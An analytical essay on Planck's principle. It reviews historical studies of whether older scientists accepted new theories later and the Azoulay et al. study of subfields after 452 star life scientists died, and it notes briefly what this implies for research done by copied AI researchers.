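# Do scientific fields change when a dominant scientist dies? The evidence, and what it implies for copied AI researchers

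## What Planck claimed and how it can be tested

Planck's principle is the claim that a new scientific theory prevails because its opponents die and a new generation replaces them, not because the opponents change their minds. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), who in 1900 introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete units, or quanta. Historians, philosophers and sociologists of science have argued over the claim for decades, and economists have since joined the debate, using large sets of publication data.

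Planck made the claim in *A Scientific Autobiography*, which appeared in English in 1949. He wrote that a new truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents" but because they "eventually die" and people who grew up with the idea take their place. The original German sentence, reproduced on the website Today in Science History, is milder. It has the verb *pflegt* ("tends to"), which the English translator left out, so Planck was describing what usually happens. In a second passage, reproduced on the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site, MacTutor, he wrote that an innovation "rarely" wins its opponents over and that Saul seldom becomes Paul. The German sentence and the second passage both leave room for some opponents to change their minds.

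### The quarrel behind the remark

The remark grew out of a dispute about heat. Planck wrote his doctoral thesis, finished in 1879, on the second law of thermodynamics. In his formulation, nobody can completely undo the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one. The total entropy of all the bodies involved increases in every such process, so entropy tracks its direction. By Planck's own account, the thesis had no effect. Hermann von Helmholtz, the leading physicist in Berlin, probably never read it, and his colleague Gustav Kirchhoff rejected its argument. After Kirchhoff's death, Planck accepted an invitation in the spring of 1889 to succeed him in Berlin. Planck reports this without comment, but succeeding a critic who had died is a literal example of his principle.

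Planck had in mind a later dispute with the school of "energetics" around the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, which held that heat passing from a high temperature to a low one is just like a weight sinking from a greater height to a smaller one. Planck thought the two processes differed fundamentally, because a sinking weight can, in principle, lift another weight and leave nothing permanently changed, while heat conduction always leaves a permanent change. He complained that his arguments "fell on deaf ears" and that nobody could get a hearing against men of Ostwald's authority.

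Energetics did lose, but Planck's explanation of how it lost does not fit easily with the lesson he drew. He credited Ludwig Boltzmann, the Austrian physicist who derived the growth of entropy from the motion of atoms, and called his own part in the struggle "entirely superfluous". By that account, Boltzmann's argument defeated energetics. Planck's own arguments also had somewhat more effect than he remembered. Albert Einstein, in an admiring essay, *Max Planck as Scientist*, judged that Planck's 1896 article against energetics had undoubtedly influenced people working in the area.

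Planck was also a convert himself. *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work* (1966), by the historian of physics Martin Klein, describes how Planck spent the 1890s treating the second law as absolute and rejecting Boltzmann's view that entropy only very probably increases. In 1900 he needed a theoretical basis for his new formula for heat radiation, and after everything else had failed he adopted Boltzmann's statistical method, a step he later called "an act of desperation". He took up Einstein's theory of relativity with interest as soon as it appeared in 1905, but in 1910 he was on the conservative side again, still rejecting Einstein's proposal that light consists of particles of energy, a combination that age alone would hardly predict.

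### Samuelson's funerals and Kuhn's converts

"Science advances one funeral at a time" is not Planck's sentence. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Adage*, a query to fellow word historians, reported that the economist Paul Samuelson used the adage in 1975 and credited Planck. The following year, Samuelson's textbook *Economics* included the version "funeral by funeral, science progressed" in a passage on the slow acceptance of Keynes. People still credit Planck, as in the forum post *Science advances one funeral at a time*. The adage leaves out the new generation, which was half of Planck's point. It can also suggest that one particular scientist's death can change a field, which Planck did not claim.

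Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, used Planck's remark differently in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The book's central idea is the paradigm, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, supplies a field with its puzzles and the tools for solving them. Normal science is the everyday work of solving those puzzles within the paradigm, much as a chess player tries out moves without questioning the rules. Puzzles that resist every attempt are anomalies, and if they are troubling enough, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and the field enters a crisis. A scientific revolution, or paradigm change, follows if a rival paradigm takes over.

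Kuhn quotes Planck in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, but he argues that most scientists "can be reached in one way or another". In his account, they convert a few at a time until only a handful of elderly holdouts remain, whose resistance ends when they die. He also quotes Darwin, who did not expect to convince experienced naturalists and looked to the young ones instead. Two of Kuhn's cases seem to support Planck and Darwin. Copernicus made few converts for almost a century after his death, and the chemist Joseph Priestley never accepted the oxygen theory. Other cases show scientists changing their minds fairly quickly. Few chemists hesitated more than a decade before granting that Lavoisier's oxygen theory fitted the facts better than its rival. French resistance to the wave theory of light collapsed when Augustin Fresnel demonstrated a bright spot in the middle of a disc's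 shadow, which an opponent had derived from the theory to show that it was absurd.

Kuhn also defended the holdouts. He argued that their confidence that the old paradigm will solve its remaining problems keeps people working on it long enough to find out exactly where it fails. If he is right, a field that lost its holdouts too early would miss some of what that work reveals.

### Three claims under one name

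People who cite Planck may mean any of three things. The age claim is that older scientists accept new theories later than younger ones do. Planck's principle proper is that a field's average opinion shifts more through replacement, as some people leave and others join, than through conversion, as scientists already in the field change their minds. The dominance claim is that one powerful person's presence holds back alternatives for as long as he or she is active.

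Each of these claims can be true without the others. Suppose older chemists accept a new theory five years after younger ones, but all of them do so before retiring. Then the age claim is true but Planck's principle is false. A field might also change through replacement alone without ever having a dominant figure. Or a dominant figure might keep rival work out of the journals, and colleagues who had privately doubted her for years might convert within months of her death.

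Writers still treat these claims as one. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) cites research on the deaths of elite scientists as confirmation of Planck, and Chemistry World reported the same research under the title *Science really does advance one funeral at a time, study suggests*. But that research bears mainly on the dominance claim. It covers the unexpected deaths of 452 life scientists, according to Physics World's *Science flourishes when leading researchers die*. In a field of 100 people, one death can move the share who accept a theory by about one percentage point, so any larger change has to come from what everybody else does afterwards. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is more careful, and says a field's inertia often comes from the position and influence of its established members rather than from their age alone.

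### Splitting a change into conversion and replacement

A made-up example shows how to separate the effect of turnover from the effect of scientists changing their minds. Of 100 scientists, 20 accept a new theory and 80 reject it. Over some years, 30 people leave the field, 3 who accept the theory and 27 who reject it. Another 30 join, and 27 of them accept it. Of the 53 who rejected the theory and stayed, 30 change their minds.

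| | Accept | Reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| After 30 leave | 17 | 53 | 70 |
| After 30 join | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| After 30 convert | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Acceptance rises by 54, from 20 to 74. Conversion accounts for 30 of that. Replacement accounts for 24, since the field gained 27 accepters with the newcomers and lost 3 with the leavers. For a field of constant size the general rule is:

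change in acceptance = (1 − r) × (s₁ − s₀) + r × (j − l)

Here r is the share of places that pass to someone new. Among those who stay, the share of accepters is s₀ before and s₁ after. The share of accepters is j among those who join and l among those who leave. With the numbers above, conversion contributes 0.7 × (47/70 − 17/70) = 0.30 and replacement contributes 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.24.

The formula limits how much replacement can explain, even when records are too poor to show which individuals converted. Replacement can contribute at most r, the share of the field that turned over, because the most it can do is swap a rejecter for an accepter in every place that changes hands. If acceptance rose by 54 points while only 30 per cent of the field turned over, at least 24 points must have come from conversion. A theory that sweeps a field in five years can't owe its success mainly to replacement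 unless a great many people left in that time.

However, this split does not show what would have happened if nobody had left. That depends on how many of the 27 rejecters who left would have converted. If they had converted at the same rate as the rejecters who stayed (30 out of 53), about 15 would have done so, and acceptance would have reached roughly 65 without turnover. In that case, turnover made a difference of only 9 points. If none would have converted, acceptance would have stopped at 50, and turnover made the full difference of 24 points. Head counts alone therefore cannot show whether turnover had the smaller effect or one almost three times as large.

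### Which studies test which claim

Researchers usually test the age claim with historical case studies. They list the scientists who lived through a controversy, find each one's year of birth and the date they first accepted the theory in print, and check whether the older ones accepted it later. The method needs only a good archive, but it has two weaknesses. Scientists who died before accepting the theory have no acceptance date, and leaving them out makes the older group look more flexible than it was. Older scientists also tend to have higher rank, stronger reputations and more years invested in the older theory, so a late acceptance by a sixty-year-old may have little to do with age.

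A gap between old and young is not enough to establish Planck's principle either, as shown by the chemists who all changed their minds before retirement. To establish it, a researcher has to follow individual scientists over time and record who left, who joined and who switched. Publication databases make this possible for whole fields at once, but they record what scientists write about, which is an imperfect guide to what they believe. A chemist may take up a new topic because grants are available for it.

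Formal models, including computer simulations, can isolate the effect of turnover because the modeller can vary it while keeping the rules of persuasion fixed. In *Social Effects in Science* (2009), simulated scientists who mostly talk to like-minded neighbours develop increasingly extreme opinions. Replacing some of them with newcomers who hold milder views helps the correct theory spread, as long as the agents who run experiments trust their own results enough. This result shows that turnover can matter under those assumptions, but estimating how much it matters in an actual field requires data.

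The natural way to test the dominance claim is to see what happens when the dominant person dies. Economists who run this test start with a star, a scientist in the small elite of a field by funding, citations, patents or honours. They define subfields around each star, each consisting of the articles closest in content to one of the star's papers. A collaborator is anyone who published with the star before the death, and everyone else is a non-collaborator. An outsider is someone who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. If the star had been keeping people out, outsiders should start publishing in the subfield after the death.

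Comparing a subfield before and after its star's death would mislead, because most fields change over time anyway. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same years in a similar unaffected group. Suppose outsiders publish 10 articles a year in a subfield before its star dies and 16 a year afterwards, while the number goes from 10 to 12 in a similar subfield whose star survives. The estimated effect of the death is the first increase minus the second, or 4 articles a year. This works only if both subfields would have changed by the same amount had the star lived, which is why researchers look for unexpected deaths. A scientist who retires may be leaving because the subfield has few promising questions left, and the departure could then be wrongly blamed for the subfield's later decline.

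Even a clean result of this kind does not settle Planck's own claim. We can tell from article counts that outsiders entered the field, but not whether the star had opposed a new truth, and some stars will have introduced it themselves.

The question matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because some proposals would have AI systems imitate human researchers. A copied lead researcher is an AI system that imitates one trusted researcher and can be run in as many copies, and for as long, as anyone wants. The copies would never have to leave the field, so if they made up most of it, a new theory would have to succeed almost entirely by persuading existing researchers. The copies might also have correlated errors, meaning they tend to make the same mistakes on the same questions, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence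 that they were right.

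## Historical case studies: did older scientists accept new theories later?

Charles Darwin expected young naturalists to accept evolution before their elders did. His ally Thomas Henry Huxley recommended strangling scientists on their sixtieth birthday, before age could harden them against new truths. In 1978 the philosopher of biology David Hull and two colleagues, Tessner and Diamond, tested Darwin's expectation in *Planck's Principle*, published in *Science*. They determined which scientists in a British sample had accepted evolution by 1869, ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

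### British scientists and Darwin

The blog Nintil gives the main figures in a review of research on age and science. Of 67 scientists, 50 had accepted evolution after ten years. Their average age was 39.6, while the other 17 averaged 48.1. Yet age accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in who accepted evolution. Among the 50 who did, older scientists accepted it about as early as younger ones.

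The relationship can be this weak despite the age gap because ages varied so much within each group. With 50 people in one group and 17 in the other, a gap of 8.5 years accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation only if the standard deviation of the ages (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is at least 12 years. If the ages in each group followed a bell curve, someone who met one accepter and one holdout and guessed that the older man was the holdout would be right at most about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten for a coin toss.

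The finding about speed covers only the 50 accepters. It leaves out the 17 holdouts, who were older on average and would have had the latest acceptance dates. Statisticians who study survival times would include the holdouts and count each as taking more than ten years, which would restore some of the link between age and delay.

Some people cite the age gap in these numbers as confirmation of Planck's principle, but the philosopher of science K. Brad Wray, in *Reflections on Method in Philosophy of Science*, cites the small effect of age and concludes that the principle is "a myth". He also points out that Hull and his colleagues dated when scientists accepted that species evolve, not when they accepted natural selection, Darwin's explanation of how species evolve. Nearly every biologist accepted evolution by 1880, but natural selection lost ground to rival explanations in the last decades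 of the century. If Hull and his colleagues had dated acceptance of natural selection, they would probably have counted far fewer converts of any age.

Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker returned to the question in *Planck's Principle Revisited* (1995). In *Max Planck on innovation and age*, the paediatrician Howard Fischer cites their note for a study of the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869, which found that age had no influence on the acceptance of evolution. But he also cites Wray for the same sentence, and Wray describes the 1978 study, so it is unclear which study the 78 scientists come from. Either way, the theory and decade are the same as in the 1978 study, so the result should not count as a second historical case. According to Nintil, the 1995 note also concluded that age had little or no effect on the acceptance of cliometrics or plate tectonics.

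### Economic historians and cliometrics

Arthur Diamond, one of Hull's two co-authors, used cliometrics as the case for a second test of the age claim. Cliometrics is the study of economic history with economic theory and statistics. It grew out of traditional economic history in the late 1950s, and according to Diebolt and Haupert (2021) it has since either taken over the field or become redundant, depending on one's point of view.

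Diamond (1980), in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, recorded the years of birth and doctorate for 117 people and classified each as a cliometrician or a non-cliometrician. He seems to have drawn them from the Economic History Association's 1977 directory of members, and he wrote that there was "no special reason" for stopping at the 117th. He then used a logit model to estimate how the odds of being a cliometrician changed with year of birth. The relationship was statistically significant, but year of birth again accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variance.

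This design records who was a cliometrician about twenty years after the movement began, but not when they accepted the method. Members who learned it as graduate students never had to change their minds, so including them makes the young look more receptive than they were. That should have widened the gap between the generations, so it is striking that the relationship between age and acceptance was still so weak. Diamond's classification may also have missed people who thought cliometrics was sound but did not need it in their own work.

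Diamond noted that economists have a reason to expect older scholars to adopt new methods more slowly: learning a method takes time, and someone five years from retirement has little time left to benefit from it. A historian who declines to learn econometrics at 62 might still agree that the econometricians are right. If so, an age gap in the use of a method is poor evidence that older people are harder to persuade.

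He had also tried to run the test on marginal utility, the theory that the value of a good depends on the benefit of one more unit of it. He considered the result of questionable value because the sample was small and he had trouble pinning down the year in which each economist accepted the theory. Worse, the accepters on his list had been between 4 and 34 years old in 1871, the date he used for the theory's invention, so the list could not show whether older economists resisted it.

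### Earth scientists and plate tectonics

Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large plates that move slowly over the layer beneath. Its forerunner was continental drift, which the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists rejected in the 1920s. Geologists changed their minds in the 1960s because of new data from the sea floor and from magnetism in rocks. The physicist James Trefil writes that the scientific community gave up its belief in a fixed Earth in less than five years.

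Replacement can't explain most of that rise in acceptance. If careers last 40 years and a field stays the same size, about an eighth of its places change hands in five years, so replacement could raise acceptance by at most 12.5 percentage points. Growth brings in more newcomers, but even if the field had also grown by 5 per cent a year, people who joined in those five years would have made up only about 31 per cent of it at the end. The rest of those who accepted the theory must already have been in the field and changed their minds.

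In *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988), Peter Messeri examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists who were active in relevant research in the 1960s and early 1970s. He looked for the year each scientist adopted a research programme that assumed a mobile crust instead of a fixed one. He also collected information on their training, careers and research interests to separate the effect of age from the effects of specialism and eminence.

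The older scientists adopted the new programme first. Up to 1963, its few adopters were on average 19 years further into their careers than those who had not adopted it. Among those who adopted it in 1964, the difference was 23 years. The gap narrowed only when opinion began to shift in 1966, and then it reversed, with the newer adopters younger than the people still holding out. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, suggest that the older scientists had more secure jobs and so risked less by holding unorthodox views. They also describe the case as one in which a theory won wide acceptance without needing a change of generation.

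The early averages come from a small number of people, so one or two veterans could have changed them a lot. The sample also comes from the part of the world where drift had the worst reputation. *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, an account of the controversy published by the National Center for Science Education, an American non-profit, describes American geologists as the most hostile to drift and Europeans as less so. Few North Americans worked on the Southern Hemisphere, so drift answered questions they weren't studying. A young European may have had less to lose by taking drift seriously, so Messeri's age pattern might well look different in a European sample.

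A bigger difficulty is choosing the starting date. Acceptance took about five years if counted from the discoveries of the mid-1960s, but more than fifty if counted from Wegener's proposal. Over that longer period, almost everyone who had first rejected him retired or died, which looks much more like Planck's account. The choice depends on whether geologists in the 1920s and the 1960s were judging the same theory, and Trefil argues that they were not. Wegener's version included false claims, such as a steady rise in the average height of the continents, and lacked a mechanism that could move them. On that view, his critics had good reasons to reject him, and their successors changed their minds when the evidence changed. But turnover between the 1920s and the 1960s may still have had a slower influence, and Messeri's sample starts too late to measure it.

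### High-risk and low-risk periods

Messeri explains the reversal by arguing that age affects both how safely scientists can adopt a new theory and how willing they are to do so, and that the level of risk determines which matters more. In a high-risk period, most of the field regards the theory as controversial or even heretical, and supporting it can damage a career. Established scientists can survive that, while someone who still needs a job or a first grant often can't, so the earliest supporters should be mid-career or senior. In a low-risk period, the theory is a respectable contender or already has a sizeable following. Willingness then matters more than security, and young scientists should adopt the theory faster because they have less invested in the old one.

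The history of chemistry gives some support to the idea that established scientists are more willing to risk adopting a new theory early. Messeri discusses a study by McCann of scientific papers published between 1760 and 1795, in which younger authors were more likely to use Lavoisier's oxygen theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged, and the young took the lead only after 1785, when chemists in general were converting. The early converts also had close ties to Lavoisier, so they may have adopted the theory first because they heard the arguments first. Those who propose a new theory take the greatest risk, and Wray found that middle-aged scientists were more likely than any other age group to have made the revolutions Kuhn discusses. Fischer gives their average age as 38, which is hardly senior, so this is weak support at best.

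Applied to Darwin, the distinction predicts three waves of acceptance. Established naturalists accept evolution first, while it is still scandalous. Younger ones follow in large numbers once it is respectable. Older stragglers accept it last, if at all. If the three waves were equally large and evenly spaced, with average ages of 45, 35 and 45, a researcher would find no steady relationship between age and date of acceptance, because the first and last waves would cancel out. Those who never accepted evolution could still be older on average than those who did. Hull, Tessner and Diamond reported this pattern, so the distinction can reconcile their results with Messeri's.

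But their results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that age made no difference to most scientists and mattered only for a stubborn minority. Plotting the average age of new accepters by year would help distinguish the two explanations. The average should fall and then rise again if there were three waves, and stay roughly level if there were none. The published averages for accepters and holdouts do not show which is right. Career risk may also have worked differently in Victorian Britain, where several leading naturalists, including Darwin, lived on private wealth and had no post to lose. Messeri already knew the oxygen and Darwin studies when he framed his hypothesis, so only the plate tectonics case tests it on new evidence.

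### What the samples leave out

Darwin's evolution, cliometrics and plate tectonics were all eventually accepted. If a field's senior members permanently block a good idea, it never becomes famous, and historians don't test how quickly scientists accepted it. Studying only successful theories therefore tends to make scientists look more persuadable than they are. It also makes early acceptance look like good judgement, when some early adopters may accept new ideas too easily. In a 1988 study, Diamond examined a theory that failed, polywater, a supposed new form of water that chemists eventually traced to impurities. According to Nintil, young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in it. This counts against the idea that young scientists are generally drawn to new ideas, although it is only one case.

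"Openness to scientific innovation", a chapter in the *Handbook of Genius*, covers a much larger collection of cases, with 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s and almost four thousand scientists. Nintil reports, however, that scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely to support the innovation as older ones, and that supporters were 14.6 years younger than opponents. The age gap was almost twice as wide between the most committed supporters and opponents.

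This is the best evidence for the age claim, and the small effects in the Darwin and cliometrics studies do not cancel it. But the correlation between age and acceptance varied widely around the average. It was strongest for Freud's psychoanalysis, at −0.50, where age accounted for about a quarter of the variation in acceptance. It was +0.09 for a nineteenth-century campaign by vitalists, who believed that living things have a special life force, against the idea that life can arise from non-living matter. That is less than 1 per cent of the variation and is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 43. The average also doesn't show how many opponents later changed their minds.

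Most of this research also relies on people who put their opinions in writing. Scientists who write about a controversy are likely to care about it or have a reputation to defend. A museum curator who began arranging his beetles by descent in 1862 but never wrote about it would be missing from the record. Researchers also can't correct the bias from early deaths by counting the dead as holdouts, because that makes older scientists look too stubborn. A man of 70 who rejected Darwin in 1860 and died in 1863 had three years to change his mind, while a man of 35 had the whole decade.

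Even in a perfect record, age would be correlated with rank, reputation and specialism. Much of the evidence for plate tectonics, for example, came from marine geology and seismology. If young scientists had been concentrated in those fields, they would have accepted the theory sooner because they worked with the evidence every day, and a comparison by age alone would have attributed this to their youth. Messeri's data on research interests and eminence partly address this problem, but nobody can control for everything that goes with thirty years in a profession.

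The number of scientists in a study can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Messeri's 96 earth scientists read the same journals and reacted to the same discoveries, and some of them must have persuaded others. Their decisions are good evidence of how opinion shifted in North American earth science in the 1960s, but they are closer to one observation than to 96 of how age affects the reception of theories in general.

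### How many changed their minds

The evidence on conversion is stronger than the evidence on age, because it does not depend on separating age from rank or specialism. Three quarters of the British scientists in the Darwin sample came to accept evolution within ten years. Suppose that almost no one in the field had accepted evolution in 1859, that careers lasted 40 years and that the field stayed the same size. A quarter of the scientists would then have been replaced in the decade, so replacement would have added at most 25 percentage points to the share who accepted evolution. If three quarters of those who remained converted, as in the sample, conversion would have added 56 points, more than twice as much as replacement, even on these assumptions, which favour Planck's view.

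One convert, the English physicist James Jeans, had defended a rival position. He held to equipartition, the classical rule that energy spreads evenly over all the ways in which a system can move or vibrate. For heat radiation, the rule gives the absurd result that energy keeps increasing at higher frequencies, and Klein describes Jeans's attempts to salvage it as one of the extreme positions that Planck could not accept. By 1914 Jeans had changed sides and written a report in favour of quantum theory. In the preface to a later edition of *Report on Radiation and the Quantum-Theory*, Jeans (1924) recalled that most British physicists who knew the theory at the time had been suspicious of it, so the report had to be "an apologia as well as an exposition". *Planck's principle and Jeans's conversion* (Gorham, 1991) is devoted to the case. We can't infer from one convert how common conversion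 is. But Jeans had publicly committed himself to the other side, which makes him the kind of opponent Planck thought least likely to be won over. He was still in his thirties when he changed his mind.

Messeri pointed out that Planck's own quarrel with the energeticists is a poor example of a conflict between generations. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, and Boltzmann, who did most to win the argument, was fourteen years older.

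How quickly scientists accept a theory doesn't measure how good the evidence for it was. Xavier Le Pichon, who helped develop plate tectonics, recalls in *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019) that earth scientists adopted the theory in large numbers before anyone had demonstrated it. A few important observations still seemed to contradict it, and researchers put them aside until someone could explain them. They weighed the evidence that fitted the theory against the evidence that didn't and took a risk in accepting it. In this case, the theory turned out to be right.

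Accepting a theory may also do little to change how a scientist works. According to Nintil, older researchers today are probably not especially late to admit that a central belief of their field was wrong, but they are probably slower to notice that an unfamiliar method would help them. There is weak evidence of this in citation data. The papers researchers cite get about a month older with each year of the researcher's age, according to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site.

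Some opponents held out until they died, including the naturalist Louis Agassiz on evolution and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys on continental drift. Messeri reads the history as showing that such people rarely start a conflict between generations or hold up a whole field. The samples in these studies can't confirm that they rarely hold up a field, because every scientist is counted once. A holdout who controlled grants, journals or appointments would appear as one late acceptance or one refusal, and the colleagues he had discouraged from trying the new idea would appear as slow to accept it.

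## Deaths of 452 leading life scientists: what happened in their fields

The economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested the dominance claim in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying what happened in the subfields of 452 leading US life scientists after they died.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" reports that after a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's subfields and non-collaborators published more. Outsiders wrote most of the extra papers, many of which were highly cited. The results have less to do with Planck's principle than the title suggests, because the economists chose biomedical research as an example of what Kuhn called normal science, and most of these subfields had no revolutionary theory for anyone to resist.

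### Who the stars were

Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 star scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession. Scientists counted as stars if they met any one of eight criteria, such as receiving a very large total in research grants, being among the most cited researchers in a broad field, holding 17 or more patents, or belonging to the National Academy of Sciences. Of these stars, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. The 452 had written an average of 138 papers and received an average of $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

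Only 185 of the stars died suddenly, although Physics World called the deaths unexpected. Another 229 died after a long illness, and the economists could not establish the circumstances of 37 others. They call the deaths premature only in the sense that the stars were still working. The median age at death was 61, and the oldest star was 91.

### From one yeast paper to a subfield

Ira Herskowitz, a yeast geneticist at the University of California, San Francisco, died of pancreatic cancer in 2003. He was the last author on 12 papers in the five years before his death. In the life sciences the last author is normally the head of the laboratory, so these were the papers most closely associated with him. One of them, published in *Science* in 1998, described how yeast genes switch on and off as the cells form spores.

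To find the subfield around this paper, the economists used the related-articles function of PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research. The function scores how closely two articles are related, based on the terms they share in their titles, abstracts and the subject headings that professional indexers assign. For each shared term, it multiplies the term's weights in the two articles, then adds up the results. A term has more weight if it is rare in the database and appears often in the article. Two papers that both mention the yeast protein NDT80 therefore score higher than two that merely mention proteins.

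The function returned 72 research articles for the 1998 paper, after the economists had removed reviews, articles from after 2006 and a few from minor journals. Those 72 articles are one subfield. Azoulay and colleagues report in their online appendix that eight of them had one of Herskowitz's collaborators as an author and that only 22 cited his paper. The economists applied the same procedure to his 11 other papers, and across all 452 stars it produced 3,076 subfields. These overlap very little, with half of all pairs from the same star sharing no articles.

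The economists used text similarity instead of citations because they most needed to count outsiders who worked on the same question as the star but ignored the star's work. A subfield made up of papers that cite Herskowitz, for example, would exclude those outsiders. However, text similarity also produces very small subfields. The average one had accumulated 76 articles by the year of the star's death, so "subfield" here means something closer to a single research problem than to yeast genetics as a whole.

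### Choosing the comparison subfields

Each subfield also needed controls, which were similar subfields whose star had not died. For every paper by a dead star, the economists looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a living star. They kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations and a star at a similar career stage. Herskowitz's yeast paper has ten such controls. In one, on how the hepatitis C virus behaves in the body, the last author was Alan Perelson, a biophysicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The two men earned their doctorates within a year of each other, and both papers were among the most cited 1 per cent for their age.

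The economists then used the same PubMed function to build a subfield around each control paper, and gave each subfield the death year of its match. Perelson's subfield therefore has a pretend death in 2003. The 31,142 control subfields belonged to 5,809 living stars, with about ten controls for every subfield that lost its star.

Research on a virus in human patients is an odd comparison for research on yeast forming spores, because the controls account for the age and prominence of a line of research but not its subject. If yeast genetics had boomed after 2003, the boom would have looked like an effect of Herskowitz's death. With 452 deaths spread over 29 years, such coincidences should mostly cancel out, unless stars tended to die just as their topics were about to recover. There is no sign of that in the data. By the year of death, subfields that lost their star had almost the same average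 number of articles as the controls (76 and 77), and the output of both groups had followed similar trends until then.

### The estimating equation

The main results come from one equation:

E[yᵢₜ | Xᵢₜ] = exp[β₀ + β₁ AFTER_DEATHᵢₜ + β₂ (AFTER_DEATHᵢₜ × TREATᵢ) + f(AGEᵢₜ) + δₜ + γᵢ]

The left side is the expected number of articles y in subfield i in year t, given the information X on the right. β₀ is a constant. The other terms work as follows:

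- AFTER_DEATH is 0 until the star dies and 1 from the following year. Control subfields use their pretend death year. β₁ therefore captures any change around that time that both groups share.
- TREAT is 1 if the star really died and 0 in a control subfield. β₂ measures how much more the output of the subfields that lost a star changed, which is the estimated effect of the death.
- f(AGE) allows for the rise and fall of a subfield as years pass since the star's original paper.
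- δ is a separate adjustment for each calendar year, because the number of journals and articles grew throughout the period.
- γ is a separate adjustment for each subfield, so that the equation compares every subfield with its own past.

Because of the exponential, the equation compares proportions instead of differences. If a control subfield drops from 5 articles a year to 4, and a similar subfield that loses its star drops from 5 to 4.34, they keep 80 and 86.8 per cent of their earlier output. Dividing 86.8 by 80 gives 1.085, so the estimated effect of the death is a rise of 8.5 per cent, even though both subfields shrank. The percentage effect for any coefficient β₂ is 100 × (e^β₂ − 1).

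The study covers 3,076 subfields, but all of a star's subfields lose that star on the same day, so in effect it has 452 independent events. The economists allow for this by grouping each star's subfields together when they calculate the uncertainty of their estimates.

### Fewer papers by collaborators, more by everyone else

| Author group | Change in papers | 95% interval | Change in NIH grants |
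|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborators | −20.7% | −29% to −11% | −23.3% |
| Non-collaborators | +8.6% | +3% to +15% | +11.6% |
| Everyone | +5.2% | −1% to +11% | +4.7% |

The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The estimates for total papers and total grants are both compatible with no change. The estimate for total papers is positive despite the large fall among collaborators because collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers in these subfields.

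The 8.6 and 20 per cent figures are average differences over all the years after a death. *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?*, an article in the online science magazine Undark, mistakenly presents them as yearly rates of change. At 8.6 per cent a year, non-collaborators' output would double in less than nine years. The gap between the two groups did widen over time, though, and after five years the rise among non-collaborators was large enough to offset the fall among collaborators.

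The economists could identify authors only if they were on the faculty of an American medical school or had NIH funding. If Herskowitz had a coauthor at a German university, that person's later papers would count as a non-collaborator's. If such coauthors also published less after a star's death, the rise among true non-collaborators was larger than 8.6 per cent.

### How large the rise was

Neither group of subfields grew after the deaths. Output in both peaked about two years before the real or pretend death and then declined, more slowly where the star had died. The peak is partly an artefact, as the economists acknowledge in the appendix. They started with papers from the last five years of each star's life, and PubMed's function finds more related articles from around the year of the starting paper than from other years. This shouldn't bias the comparison, since the function treats both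 groups alike, but it makes the falling numbers poor evidence that the stars' research had run its course.

The rise was small in absolute terms. According to the appendix, non-collaborators published an average of 3.3 papers a year in each subfield, so an increase of 8.6 per cent is about 0.3 of a paper a year. A simpler model in the appendix, which estimates the number of papers directly, gives 0.4. The average star had about seven subfields, so a death added roughly two or three papers a year across all of them.

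Azoulay and colleagues write that the fall in collaborators' output largely offsets this gain, but the offset appears smaller in their own figures. In the simpler model, collaborators published about 0.15 fewer papers a year in each subfield, a drop equal to little more than a third of what non-collaborators added.

But the counts also leave out every paper by the star. The economists excluded these so that the end of the star's own publishing would not look like a response to the death. Stars had written or co-written about 15 per cent of the papers in their subfields. If they would have kept up that share had they lived, a 5.2 per cent rise in everyone else's output would still have left their subfields with about a tenth fewer papers. This is a rough estimate, because many stars would have slowed down or moved on, but it makes it unlikely that the deaths increased the subfields' total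 output.

### Highly cited papers and sudden deaths

The case that the deaths helped therefore depends more on which papers outsiders and other non-collaborators wrote than on how many. The economists ranked every paper by its citations against all articles published in the same year, using more than 17 million articles across all years. They then estimated the effect separately for each rank and, in the appendix, split the results by type of death.

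| Citation rank of non-collaborators' papers | All deaths | After long illness | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | +8.6% | +13.7% | +2.6% |
| Bottom quarter | −2.8% | +4.4% | −9.7% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% | +8.5% | −6.7% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% | +9.7% | −3.9% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13.3% | +16.3% | +9.4% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26.1% | +23.9% | +27.5% |
| Top 1 per cent | +37.7% | +39.5% | +36.3% |

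Sudden deaths provide the cleaner test. Stars who know they are dying can choose successors and hand over projects, and their colleagues can start adjusting before the death. Sudden deaths produced no detectable rise in the total number of papers by non-collaborators. The estimate is 2.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, compared with 13.7 per cent after long illnesses. The difference between the two estimates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so chance could explain it. But the sudden deaths alone provide no good evidence that non-collaborators published more.

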